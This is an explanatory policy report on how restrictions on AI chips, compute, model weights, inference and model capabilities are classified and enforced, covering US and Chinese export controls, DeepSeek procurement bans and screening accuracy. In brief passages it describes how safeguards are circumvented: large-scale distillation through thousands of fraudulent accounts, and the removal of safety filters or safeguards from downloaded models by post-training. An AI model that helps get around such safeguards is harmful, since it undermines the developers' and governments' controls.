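# Restrictions on access to AI systems and compute: how they are classified and how far each kind can be enforced

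## What is there to restrict, from the chip to the model's answer?

Restrictions on access to AI are rules, contract terms and technical measures meant to keep a person, company or country from building, obtaining or using an AI system, or the computing power behind it. Governments impose some of them by law. In October 2022, the United States prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union places extra duties on the developers of the largest models. Companies impose others when they keep a model on their own servers, sell it only to vetted customers, or have it decline certain requests.

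These measures act on different things along the long chain of production that starts in a chip factory and ends with text on a user's screen. They range from files to heavy, expensive objects that are easy to count.

### Chips and the buildings that house them

Few factories make the most advanced chips. According to an undated overview by the think tank MacroPolo, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of them. The finest of these chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies these machines, which each cost more than $150 million and take 18 months to build. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. Restrictions at the manufacturing stage keep a country from making its own replacements for the chips it cannot buy, so the US controls also cover chipmaking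 equipment, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

Compute is the processing power of finished chips, whether owned or rented. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Engineers rate a chip in operations per second and a completed computation in total operations, and the two are easy to confuse. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used both measures. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required companies to report any cluster of chips capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days.

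Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, measures the world's stock of AI chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. It calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. A restriction on chips stops a sale or a delivery. It has the advantage of acting on a physical object, since two users cannot have the same processing time and whoever possesses a chip can shut others out.

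A single chip is of little use for building a large model. Developers wire tens of thousands of them together in data centres that consume as much power as small cities, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do more than twenty times the computation used to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, each month.

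The owner of a data centre is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents used by OpenAI and 1.2 million by Anthropic at the end of 2025. Both companies rented nearly all of this compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Customers who rent chips this way have remote access to them, so a restriction can apply to the rental contract without requiring any chips to be moved.

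### Training and the weights

Training is the computation that produces a model. A modern model is a network of simple processing units. During training, the network makes predictions about a huge collection of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units whenever the predictions are wrong. These strengths are the model's weights. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

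Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, though it rates the estimate as low in precision. The largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, about 24 times as much. Larger runs may exist, since many developers no longer publish the figure. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A restriction on training would prevent the model from being created, and so prevent everything later in the chain.

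A training run produces a set of numbers called weights. Kimi K3, an unusually large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. The programmer Simon Willison reported on the day of their release that they make up a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model without repeating the training. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions over the internet, which is known as API (application programming interface) access. Kimi K3 is instead an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download it. Willison found seven providers already selling access to it on release day, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A restriction on weights has to prevent theft, transfer or publication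 before the file gets out, because nobody can recall the copies.

A developer who has a model's weights can also train it further. This is called post-training or fine-tuning, and it adapts a finished model to a purpose, typically with much less compute than pre-training took. One variant, distillation, trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. It requires access only to the stronger model's output, not its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Restricting post-training would stop people from adding abilities to an existing model or removing its safeguards. A limit designed for pre-training can miss post-training altogether. This is one reason *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists restrictions on post-training separately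 from those on training and inference.

### Running the model

Inference is the use of a model after training, when someone submits a question and the chips compute a reply. Each reply takes little compute. Kimi K3 produces text in fragments called tokens and uses about 104 billion of its weights for each one. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per weight, a reply of a thousand tokens takes some 2×10^14 FLOP, about a hundred-billionth of what GPT-4's training took. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that running a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. But all the replies together take a lot of compute. Epoch AI found that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training. Newer "reasoning" models also use more compute per reply, since they work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

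A restriction on inference stops someone from using a model that already exists, and it requires control over either the weights or the chips. When access is through an API, the provider runs the model and can refuse a customer, but with an open-weight model there may be no provider who can refuse.

The last thing that can be restricted is the model's answer. Developers usually build a system around the model, which may include filters that block harmful questions or replies, and they use post-training to shape how the model responds. A restriction at this point stops particular answers and lets the others through. Whoever operates the system controls the filters, so a person who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

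### Four kinds of restriction

Most measures fall under one or more of four headings.

A training restriction limits the creation or further development of a model, usually by the amount of compute. The EU's AI Act contains a mild one. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which classifies it as a model with systemic risk, though the presumption can be rebutted (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). This classification brings extra duties, but the threshold doesn't prohibit any training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three threshold regimes, of which only the EU's is in force. The American one is no longer in force, and the British one has no statutory basis.

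An export restriction limits transfers of chips, computing power, model weights or model access to foreign places or persons. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a group of countries that includes China.

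An inference restriction limits who may run a finished model, where, or how much. When the American developer Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. Licence terms can also restrict the use of a model that anyone may download. For example, Moonshot requires companies that sell access to hosted models and have revenue above $20 million in any twelve months to sign a separate agreement before they use Kimi K3 commercially.

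A capability restriction limits what a model will do, for everyone or for some users, while leaving its other capabilities available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced a June launch, describes one. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests that concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that appear to be aimed at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners.

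An inference restriction governs who may run the model, while a capability restriction governs what the model will do for them. One way to tell them apart is by what an excluded person can still use. In April an ordinary customer had no access to a Mythos-class model, but in June they could use one for nearly anything outside the filtered subjects. Only partners may run Mythos 5, which differs from the model open to ordinary customers only in its safeguards. It therefore seems more accurate to describe the pair as one capability restriction with exemptions for a few than to treat the limit on Mythos 5 as another inference restriction. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Laurent, 2026).

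Restricting a model's answers can come close to restricting access to the model itself. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Moonshot, a competitor promoting its own model, ran Fable 5 through a demanding programming benchmark and was switched to the weaker model on 35% of the tasks. At launch, most of biologists' professional questions went to the weaker model, so the restriction came close to denying them access to Fable 5 altogether.

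### Why the kinds overlap

Training and inference are stages in a model's life, and a capability is a property of the model. Exporting means sending something across a border. Nearly anything in the chain can be exported, so an export restriction is almost always a restriction on something else as well.

Restrictions on rented chips can fall into more than one category. The US order of 2023, since revoked, also required a report when a foreign customer rented enough cloud compute to pass the threshold for training a large model. This was an export measure because it concerned foreign customers, and also a training measure because of the threshold. It applied even if no chip left the country. In January 2026 the United States began to review sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Another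 law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), explained that one condition is that the Chinese importer vets its own customers and keeps barred parties from using the chips remotely. The rule therefore restricts who can rent the chips after they have lawfully crossed the border, whether for training or for inference.

Finished models can fall under export law too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. The order was an export control, but it restricted inference, and the reported motive was the models' capability for finding and exploiting software flaws.

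Kinds of restriction can also overlap when no border is involved. Fable 5's distillation classifier acts on individual answers, so it is a capability restriction, but it is meant to hinder the training of someone else's model.

A measure's category therefore describes it only in part. The chip licences and the June order are both export restrictions, but the licences cover buyers according to where the company is based, while the order covered users according to nationality and ended up cutting off Americans as well. A proper description of either needs four more features: its direction (whether it restricts what leaves the country, what enters it, or what happens within it), its selectivity (how narrowly it defines the people, items or uses it covers), its instrument (a ban, a licence requirement, a contract term or a technical lock) and its purpose, which determines what would count as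 success.

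## Which way does a restriction point, and whom does it single out?

An outbound restriction keeps chips, computing power or models from going to foreigners. An inbound restriction keeps foreign chips or models out of a country, or out of part of it, such as its government offices. A domestic restriction binds a country's own developers, whether or not anything crosses a border.

The American chip controls are outbound, and so was the June order against Anthropic. China has begun to consider its own outbound rules. In July 2026 the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried a report that Beijing might retaliate against American measures by limiting foreigners' access to Chinese models. In October Beijing proposed export limits on certain advanced models, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

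Domestic rules differ mainly in how much they require of developers. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Chinese developers must pass a government review of safety and content before they release a model, though according to The Standard the current rules don't cover later modifications. American developers may submit models for government testing but don't have to. These categories can overlap. The EU's act applies to any model offered on the EU market, so for an American developer it is partly an inbound rule.

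A government can also try to control dealings between two foreign companies. Until late 2026 a firm in Southeast Asia could lawfully buy advanced Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese companies, as the consultant Paul Triolo told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. It was an interim final rule, a kind that can take effect before the agency has finished considering comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says it significantly increases scrutiny of foreign data centres. According to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, suppliers need a licence to send AI chips to a large data centre in any country if the centre could provide computing power to companies from China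 or 21 other embargoed countries, and the operator has to check who owns its customers.

The United States has little direct authority over a Malaysian company that rents servers to a Chinese one. But it controls the export of American chips, so it can make the next shipment conditional on how the Malaysian company uses the chips it already has. This works only while firms in third countries still want American chips.

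### Keeping Chinese models out of American government

Most inbound restrictions on models concern DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that publishes open-weight models and runs a free app. The agency that manages the Pentagon's networks banned DeepSeek in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. By the end of that month, NASA had forbidden its staff to use DeepSeek with NASA data or on NASA devices, and the House of Representatives had told staff not to install it on official phones and computers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

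In the same weeks, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems. Such measures can be short-lived. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025 but allowed them again in April.

In the broadest American measure, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The order also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's models. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used any covered products, and must report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Most accounts date the order to July 24, 2026, though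 CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives June 26. The department didn't publish it until October 20.

The DHS order for civilian agencies excludes national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions (ExecutiveGov, *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, 2026). The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders. The civilian order is broader because it includes other companies' products built on DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) still treated the federal restrictions as current on December 4.

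The department's reasons fit part of this scope better than the rest. Its main concern is that DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. That concern applies to DeepSeek's own app, but it doesn't obviously apply to a contractor who downloads the weights and runs them on an American server. The department adds that the models themselves may contain malware or other flaws, but the research it cites found vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

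Products built on DeepSeek are also the hardest part of the order to enforce. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls them a major tracking challenge. A company can adapt an open-weight model and sell the result under a new name. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the coding tool Cursor did this with Composer 2, which it built on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. An agency that buys such a product may be unable to tell which model it uses unless the seller discloses it.

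Outside government, Americans may use Chinese models freely. In mid-November the Trump administration was discussing whether to require companies that use them to say so on their websites, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, were all Chinese. The Standard put Chinese models' share of American companies' use there at about 60% in July. OpenRouter's customers probably aren't typical, since large companies often buy directly from a developer, but judging by these numbers, a general ban would probably disrupt a lot of ordinary business.

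A ban would also face legal obstacles. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, restricts what Americans may supply to the developer but doesn't stop them from downloading what it has published. A president might instead use the emergency-powers statute, but it exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout opposes restrictions on open models, so this is an advocate's reading. It would help explain, though, why the measures now in force concern procurement, since a government needs no special power over its citizens to decide what it will buy.

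A Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would require agencies to remove DeepSeek's application and any successor made by High Flyer, which owns DeepSeek. The bill's wording seems narrower than the DHS order's, since an American firm's product built on DeepSeek's weights would not come from High Flyer.

### Keeping American chips out of China

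China restricts the chip trade on the import side. In May 2026 its customs authorities put an Nvidia graphics card, the RTX 5090D V2, on a list of banned goods, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, which cites the Financial Times. Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips* took the ban as a sign of Beijing's determination to produce its own advanced chips. Beijing was also blocking the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington had approved for certain Chinese buyers. In June, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) described a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres that would run on 80% domestic technology.

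The block on the H200 then loosened a little. In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply for limited quantities if they stated how many chips they wanted and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company still had to stay outside the mainland.

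By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips of this generation to China, and that the company gave no reason. In late 2026, China was therefore limiting the H200 through strict case-by-case approval rather than a complete ban. Most of what outsiders know about the terms of this limit comes from unnamed sources.

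An H200 needs permission from both Washington and Beijing to reach a Chinese data centre lawfully, and in 2026 Beijing's was harder to get. Washington had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies by May, according to *Business opportunity or security threat?* (Myre, 2026). Counting only American licences would greatly overestimate what China received. The shortage of chips inside China could also be wrongly attributed to American controls alone, when Beijing had partly caused it.

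China is in a fairly strong position to enforce its restrictions, since the main buyers are Chinese companies that depend on its goodwill. Even so, CNA's sources said that small quantities had come in through intermediaries. They also said that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland by the end of October, around three times the price a year earlier.

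### Six attributes, and who can observe them

Lawmakers may aim a selective restriction at a foreign army or a particular kind of misuse, but the customs officers, chip sellers and website operators who apply it rarely see either directly, so they go by some attribute they can check.

**Location** is the easiest to check when the item is a crate of chips, because the shipper and the customs service both know where it is going. A location test covers too little when the user and the chips are in different countries. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, against 7% from smuggled chips. If that is right, renting, which the location test allows, would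 supply over four times as much computing power as smuggling. The test also covers too much. Tesla's Shanghai business needed permission to buy H200s even though it belongs to an American company.

Restricting by **headquarters or ownership** closes the rental gap, and American chip rules now do so for that reason. Company registries record some of the facts, and a seller can ask for the rest, but owners can put other companies in between. The Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a firm called New Matrix. The New York Times found the firm's registered building, north-west of Beijing, empty. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* adds that corporate records tie the firm's owners to a private equity company already under US restrictions. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. That isn't proof, but the approval suggests that even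 a government review can miss warning signs that a visit to the address would reveal. Ownership rules also cover too much when they restrict a harmless subsidiary because of its parent.

**Nationality** appears on a passport, which an employer may have seen but a model provider usually hasn't. The US order of June 2026 used a nationality test, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Such a test treats citizens of allied countries like adversaries, and it misses the restricting country's own citizens who work for an adversary.

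**Named entities** are easy for a seller to look up because the government publishes the list, but the restriction doesn't cover anyone who isn't on it. The DHS order, issued in the summer of 2026, names only DeepSeek, but in September three US agencies linked DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies to large-scale distillation of American models. Reuters found a model from one of those five, Alibaba, running on a US government website. Lists can also conflict. Myre notes that Alibaba and Tencent, which Washington approved as chip buyers, are on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. In July the Defense Department (2026) told its contracting officers to treat Alibaba as such a company, with an exception under one statute while a court considered a challenge.

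Restrictions on named organizations also fail when a listed organization buys from someone who isn't listed. Northwestern Polytechnical University, on the Entity List since 2001 over alleged missile and military research, bought two H200s from a local supplier and signed five contracts to rent computing power. Reuters found this in a review of 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. Listing by name can also restrict too much, since the two chips were for the university's management school and the listing doesn't distinguish that school from a missile laboratory.

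**End use** comes closest to what lawmakers usually care about, and it's the hardest to observe. A chip seller relies on what the buyer says. A company that sells access to a model sees more, because the questions arrive on its own servers, but a question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who intends harm. Fable 5's filters diverted most biologists' professional questions for roughly this reason. A buyer's purpose can also change after a sale. The November chip rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but their chips may be able to do other work.

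**Performance** is a property of the item, so the manufacturer can publish it and a laboratory can test it, but the enforcer can't learn anything about the buyer from it. Manufacturers can also design products to stay within the limit. Nvidia made the RTX 5090D V2 to comply with US controls and meant it for Chinese gamers and 3D animators, but AI developers bought it too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent later ordered more than 3 million of another compliant card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Both cards are weaker than an H200, but a limit on each card's performance doesn't restrict how many a company can buy. When China banned the 5090D V2, gamers and animators lost access to it as well.

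### A hypothetical screening check

Even an accurate check can flag mostly the wrong people if the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a barred group. A check that flags 99% of barred accounts and clears 99% of the others would flag 990 barred accounts and about 1 million others.

The provider blocks 990 of the 1,000 barred accounts and misses 10. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts, which is 999,990. That is about 1,010 permitted accounts blocked for every barred one. For half of the blocked accounts to be barred ones, the check could wrongly flag only about one permitted account in 100,000.

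The provider could check the flagged accounts again. If the second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 980 barred accounts and 10,000 others would remain blocked. A third such check would leave about 970 barred accounts and 100 others. But in practice, errors tend to coincide. An honest customer who is travelling may fail both a location check and a payment check, and someone who has prepared a false identity may pass both.

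The ratio can be less lopsided in practice. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the hypothetical included 24,000 barred accounts, the provider would wrongly block about 42 customers for each barred account it caught. The disclosed accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy ordinary customer could easily match. A provider could not have identified them by volume alone, so it would have to look for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions.

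A restriction can single people out only as precisely as its enforcer can identify them. Lawmakers can define exactly the right group of 1,000 people, but if the provider can observe only a rough sign of membership, who loses access depends on how accurate that sign is.

### Narrow rules and broad ones

The argument for narrow rules is that they harm bystanders less. Companies also tend to apply broad rules more widely than required, since a seller risks a penalty for supplying a prohibited customer but loses only a sale by refusing a permitted one. In early November Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that after the new US rule, sellers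 of Nvidia's chips went further and told some cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule has a size threshold, an exemption and the possibility of a licence, but none of these helps a customer whom the sellers turn away.

A ban on a whole country is harder to get around than a ban on listed companies. A listed company can buy through an unlisted one, but a countrywide ban leaves no lawful buyer in the country to go through. A countrywide ban also makes breaches easier to recognise. If no one in China may have an H200, any H200 there is evidence of a breach, but if some firms may have them, an inspector has to trace each chip's paperwork.

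In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed broader restrictions in a neighbouring field, American investment in foreign AI companies. Current rules prohibit some investments and require notice of others, depending on the computation used in training and the intended use. The proposal would drop both tests and prohibit covered investment in any AI developer that falls under the programme's country rules, as Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains. The Treasury reasoned that no single measure or threshold could now distinguish advanced models, and that end uses had become "more challenging to isolate." The law firm expects the ban to reach most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product, including makers of industrial robots. The proposal is still open for comment, but it clearly shows an agency giving up selectivity because it can't observe the attributes it cares about.

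Stout would instead give the job to whoever can observe the most. A company that sells access to its model sees how accounts are created, how they pay and what they ask long before a regulator could. Stout's approach seems right where such a company exists, though the 24,000 fraudulent accounts show that a company can have the evidence and still not act on it in time. For a downloaded model there may be no such company, and the choice between a narrow and a broad restriction then depends more on how much harm a single miss would do. Two H200s add very little to a university's computing power, so a chip rule can tolerate some leakage. But one missed transfer of a model's weights could supply everyone the restriction was meant to exclude.

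## What forms do restrictions take, and what are they for?

The form of a restriction and its purpose vary independently. The United States, for example, has used licence requirements on chips to hold back China's AI industry and also, in 2025, to bargain over minerals. A restriction's purpose affects how much a missed breach matters, and its form affects how easily anyone can correct a mistake.

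### From bans to technical locks

A ban is a single decision by a legislature or an agency that applies to everyone it covers, and no official reviews individual cases afterwards unless the ban allows exceptions. In February 2026 China's commerce ministry prohibited exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to 20 Japanese entities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker*, part of a database of government measures on digital technology. An agency can issue or withdraw such an order in a day, while a ban in a statute lasts until the legislature repeals it. Those covered by a ban can go to court or request any exception it allows.

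A licence requirement forbids a transaction until an agency approves it. Giumelli (2024), in *How Targeted Measures Are Changing the Global Economy*, describes it as one of the most common forms of sanction. How restrictive it is depends on the officials' default answer. If they presume denial, the applicant has to give them a reason to approve, and the requirement can come close to a ban. If they presume approval, they need a reason to refuse, so the requirement mostly adds delay and paperwork and gives the government a record of who bought what. Case-by-case review, which the United States has applied to the H200 since January 2026, has no default answer. An agency can change the presumption without changing the list of controlled goods. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that many American officials want a presumption of denial for critical technology bound for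 any organisation in China.

Licence requirements can also take effect very quickly. Under American rules, BIS can tell a company in a confidential "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was such a letter. Anthropic received it at 5:21 in the afternoon and had to comply at once, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who Pulls the Plug*. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted certain partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the directive. A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Its customers have fewer options because the requirement doesn't apply to them, though one with employees in Canada did sue, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export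 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

A quota permits up to a fixed amount. The government sets the total and either chooses who gets a share or allocates shares first come, first served. A buyer who comes after the quota is filled has little basis for contesting the refusal, since it has nothing to do with the buyer's conduct. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set country-by-country caps on chip exports, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The WTO groups quotas with bans as quantitative restrictions, which makes sense if a ban is a quota of zero, and lists licensing separately. China's case-by-case licensing of the H200 may still have worked partly as a quota, if officials also had a total in mind.

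A duty allows an activity but attaches obligations to it above a threshold. The developer first determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold by counting the computation it used. Under the EU's AI Act, it can then argue that its model doesn't belong in the higher class. Such laws take years to pass, but the European Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation.

A voluntary undertaking is a restriction that a company chooses to adopt and can drop overnight. An American executive order of June 2, 2026 created a mechanism for voluntary cooperation on releasing advanced models. On June 26 a competitor of Anthropic's announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, Mayer Brown reports. A customer outside that group has no government decision to appeal. It's hard to know how voluntary such a promise is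 without knowing what would follow a refusal. Two weeks before that announcement, the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Trade researchers know this problem from "voluntary" export restraints, which Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, counts as trade barriers (Sancho 2026, *A Refreshed Taxonomy to Monitor Non-Tariff Measures*).

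Suppliers can write contract terms that are stricter than the law. Nvidia, for example, reportedly demanded that cloud companies earn most of their revenue outside China. A supplier can usually change its terms for the next sale, but contracts already signed can make it harder for a government to impose new restrictions. According to Lind and Mastanduno, ASML would have had to break its contracts to stop servicing its machines in China, as American officials asked. A customer who objects to a term can sue or buy elsewhere, but these options don't help much when one supplier dominates the market.

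A technical lock is built into the product, so it can refuse a request without anyone making a decision at the time. Examples include Fable 5's filters and a proposed check that would let a chip report its location. A provider can quickly update a filter on its own servers, but it may be unable to change a lock in a chip it has already sold. Users can complain to whoever operates the lock, though the operator may not respond. Contract terms and locks can be as absolute as a ban for the people they cover, so they don't really belong at the permissive end of this scale.

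### What governments want from a trade restriction

The American export-control act of 1949 gave three reasons for controlling dual-use goods: foreign policy, national security and short supply. Short supply meant keeping scarce goods at home after the war, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. That year the United States and its allies also set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO, and their officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned technologies. It was based on an informal agreement instead of a treaty, and its members disbanded it in 1994.

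Michael Mastanduno, writing in the 1980s about American trade with the Soviet Union, distinguished four strategies of economic containment. Economic warfare is meant to weaken a rival's whole economy, on the view that wealth of any kind can become military power. A strategic embargo withholds only what contributes directly to the rival's forces. Tactical linkage offers or withdraws trade to win a particular concession. Structural linkage builds up trade over many years so that the rival would lose by quarreling.

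Basic computer chips illustrate the difference between a strategic embargo and economic warfare. In the early 1980s American intelligence believed that the Soviet Union could make enough of them for its armed forces but too few for its economy. The West could have sold the Soviets these chips under a strategic embargo, but would have refused to under economic warfare. Even a strategic embargo would have withheld the know-how for making chips if the Soviets could have used it to make better ones. Current American policy looks a bit like a strategic embargo, because Washington now considers allowing sales of H200 chips to China but still controls the equipment for making advanced chips.

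In *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, Førland (1991) classifies CoCom as economic warfare and says that the many people who treat it as an example of economic sanctions are mistaken. He uses "sanctions" for measures that try to make the target change its conduct, and "economic warfare" for a continuum of policies that aim to weaken the economic base of an adversary's power. CoCom's members wanted to weaken Soviet military capabilities, not to coerce Soviet leaders. The American diplomat Troy Perkins used the term "economic warfare" more narrowly in November 1950, when he wrote that applying Soviet-level controls to China and embargoing its petroleum did not amount to "all-out American economic warfare," as ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* recounts.

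Førland's definition of strategic goods helps explain why control lists are hard to keep short. A good is strategic if the adversary produces it inefficiently and needs it, directly or indirectly, for its military potential. Importing such a good frees resources for other work. Advanced AI chips fit the definition well, since China's leading chipmaker gets far fewer usable chips from its production lines than TSMC does. Grain might also fit, for a country that has an army to feed and farms inefficiently. In both world wars, attempts to embargo only militarily important goods ended in embargoes on almost everything.

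Giumelli proposed a different scheme in 2011, which divides sanctions by whether they coerce, constrain or signal. A coercive sanction attaches a consequence to something the target does, while a constraining sanction unconditionally reduces what the target can do. A signalling sanction, as Bernatskyi (2026) describes it, declares that someone has committed an international wrong. The economic historians Broadberry and Harrison (2023) argue in *Economic Warfare in Modern History* that economic warfare is a constraining sanction under this scheme. So they would presumably call CoCom a sanction, whereas Førland would not. This disagreement is mostly about a word, but the distinction between coercing and constraining matters for judging results, because changes in Soviet conduct would not measure what CoCom's members set out to achieve.

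The chip controls of October 2022 were also constraining. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists their goals as impairing China's AI and supercomputing, preventing it from designing and making its own advanced chips, and preventing it from developing the equipment to make them. None of these goals includes a condition that China could meet to have the controls lifted.

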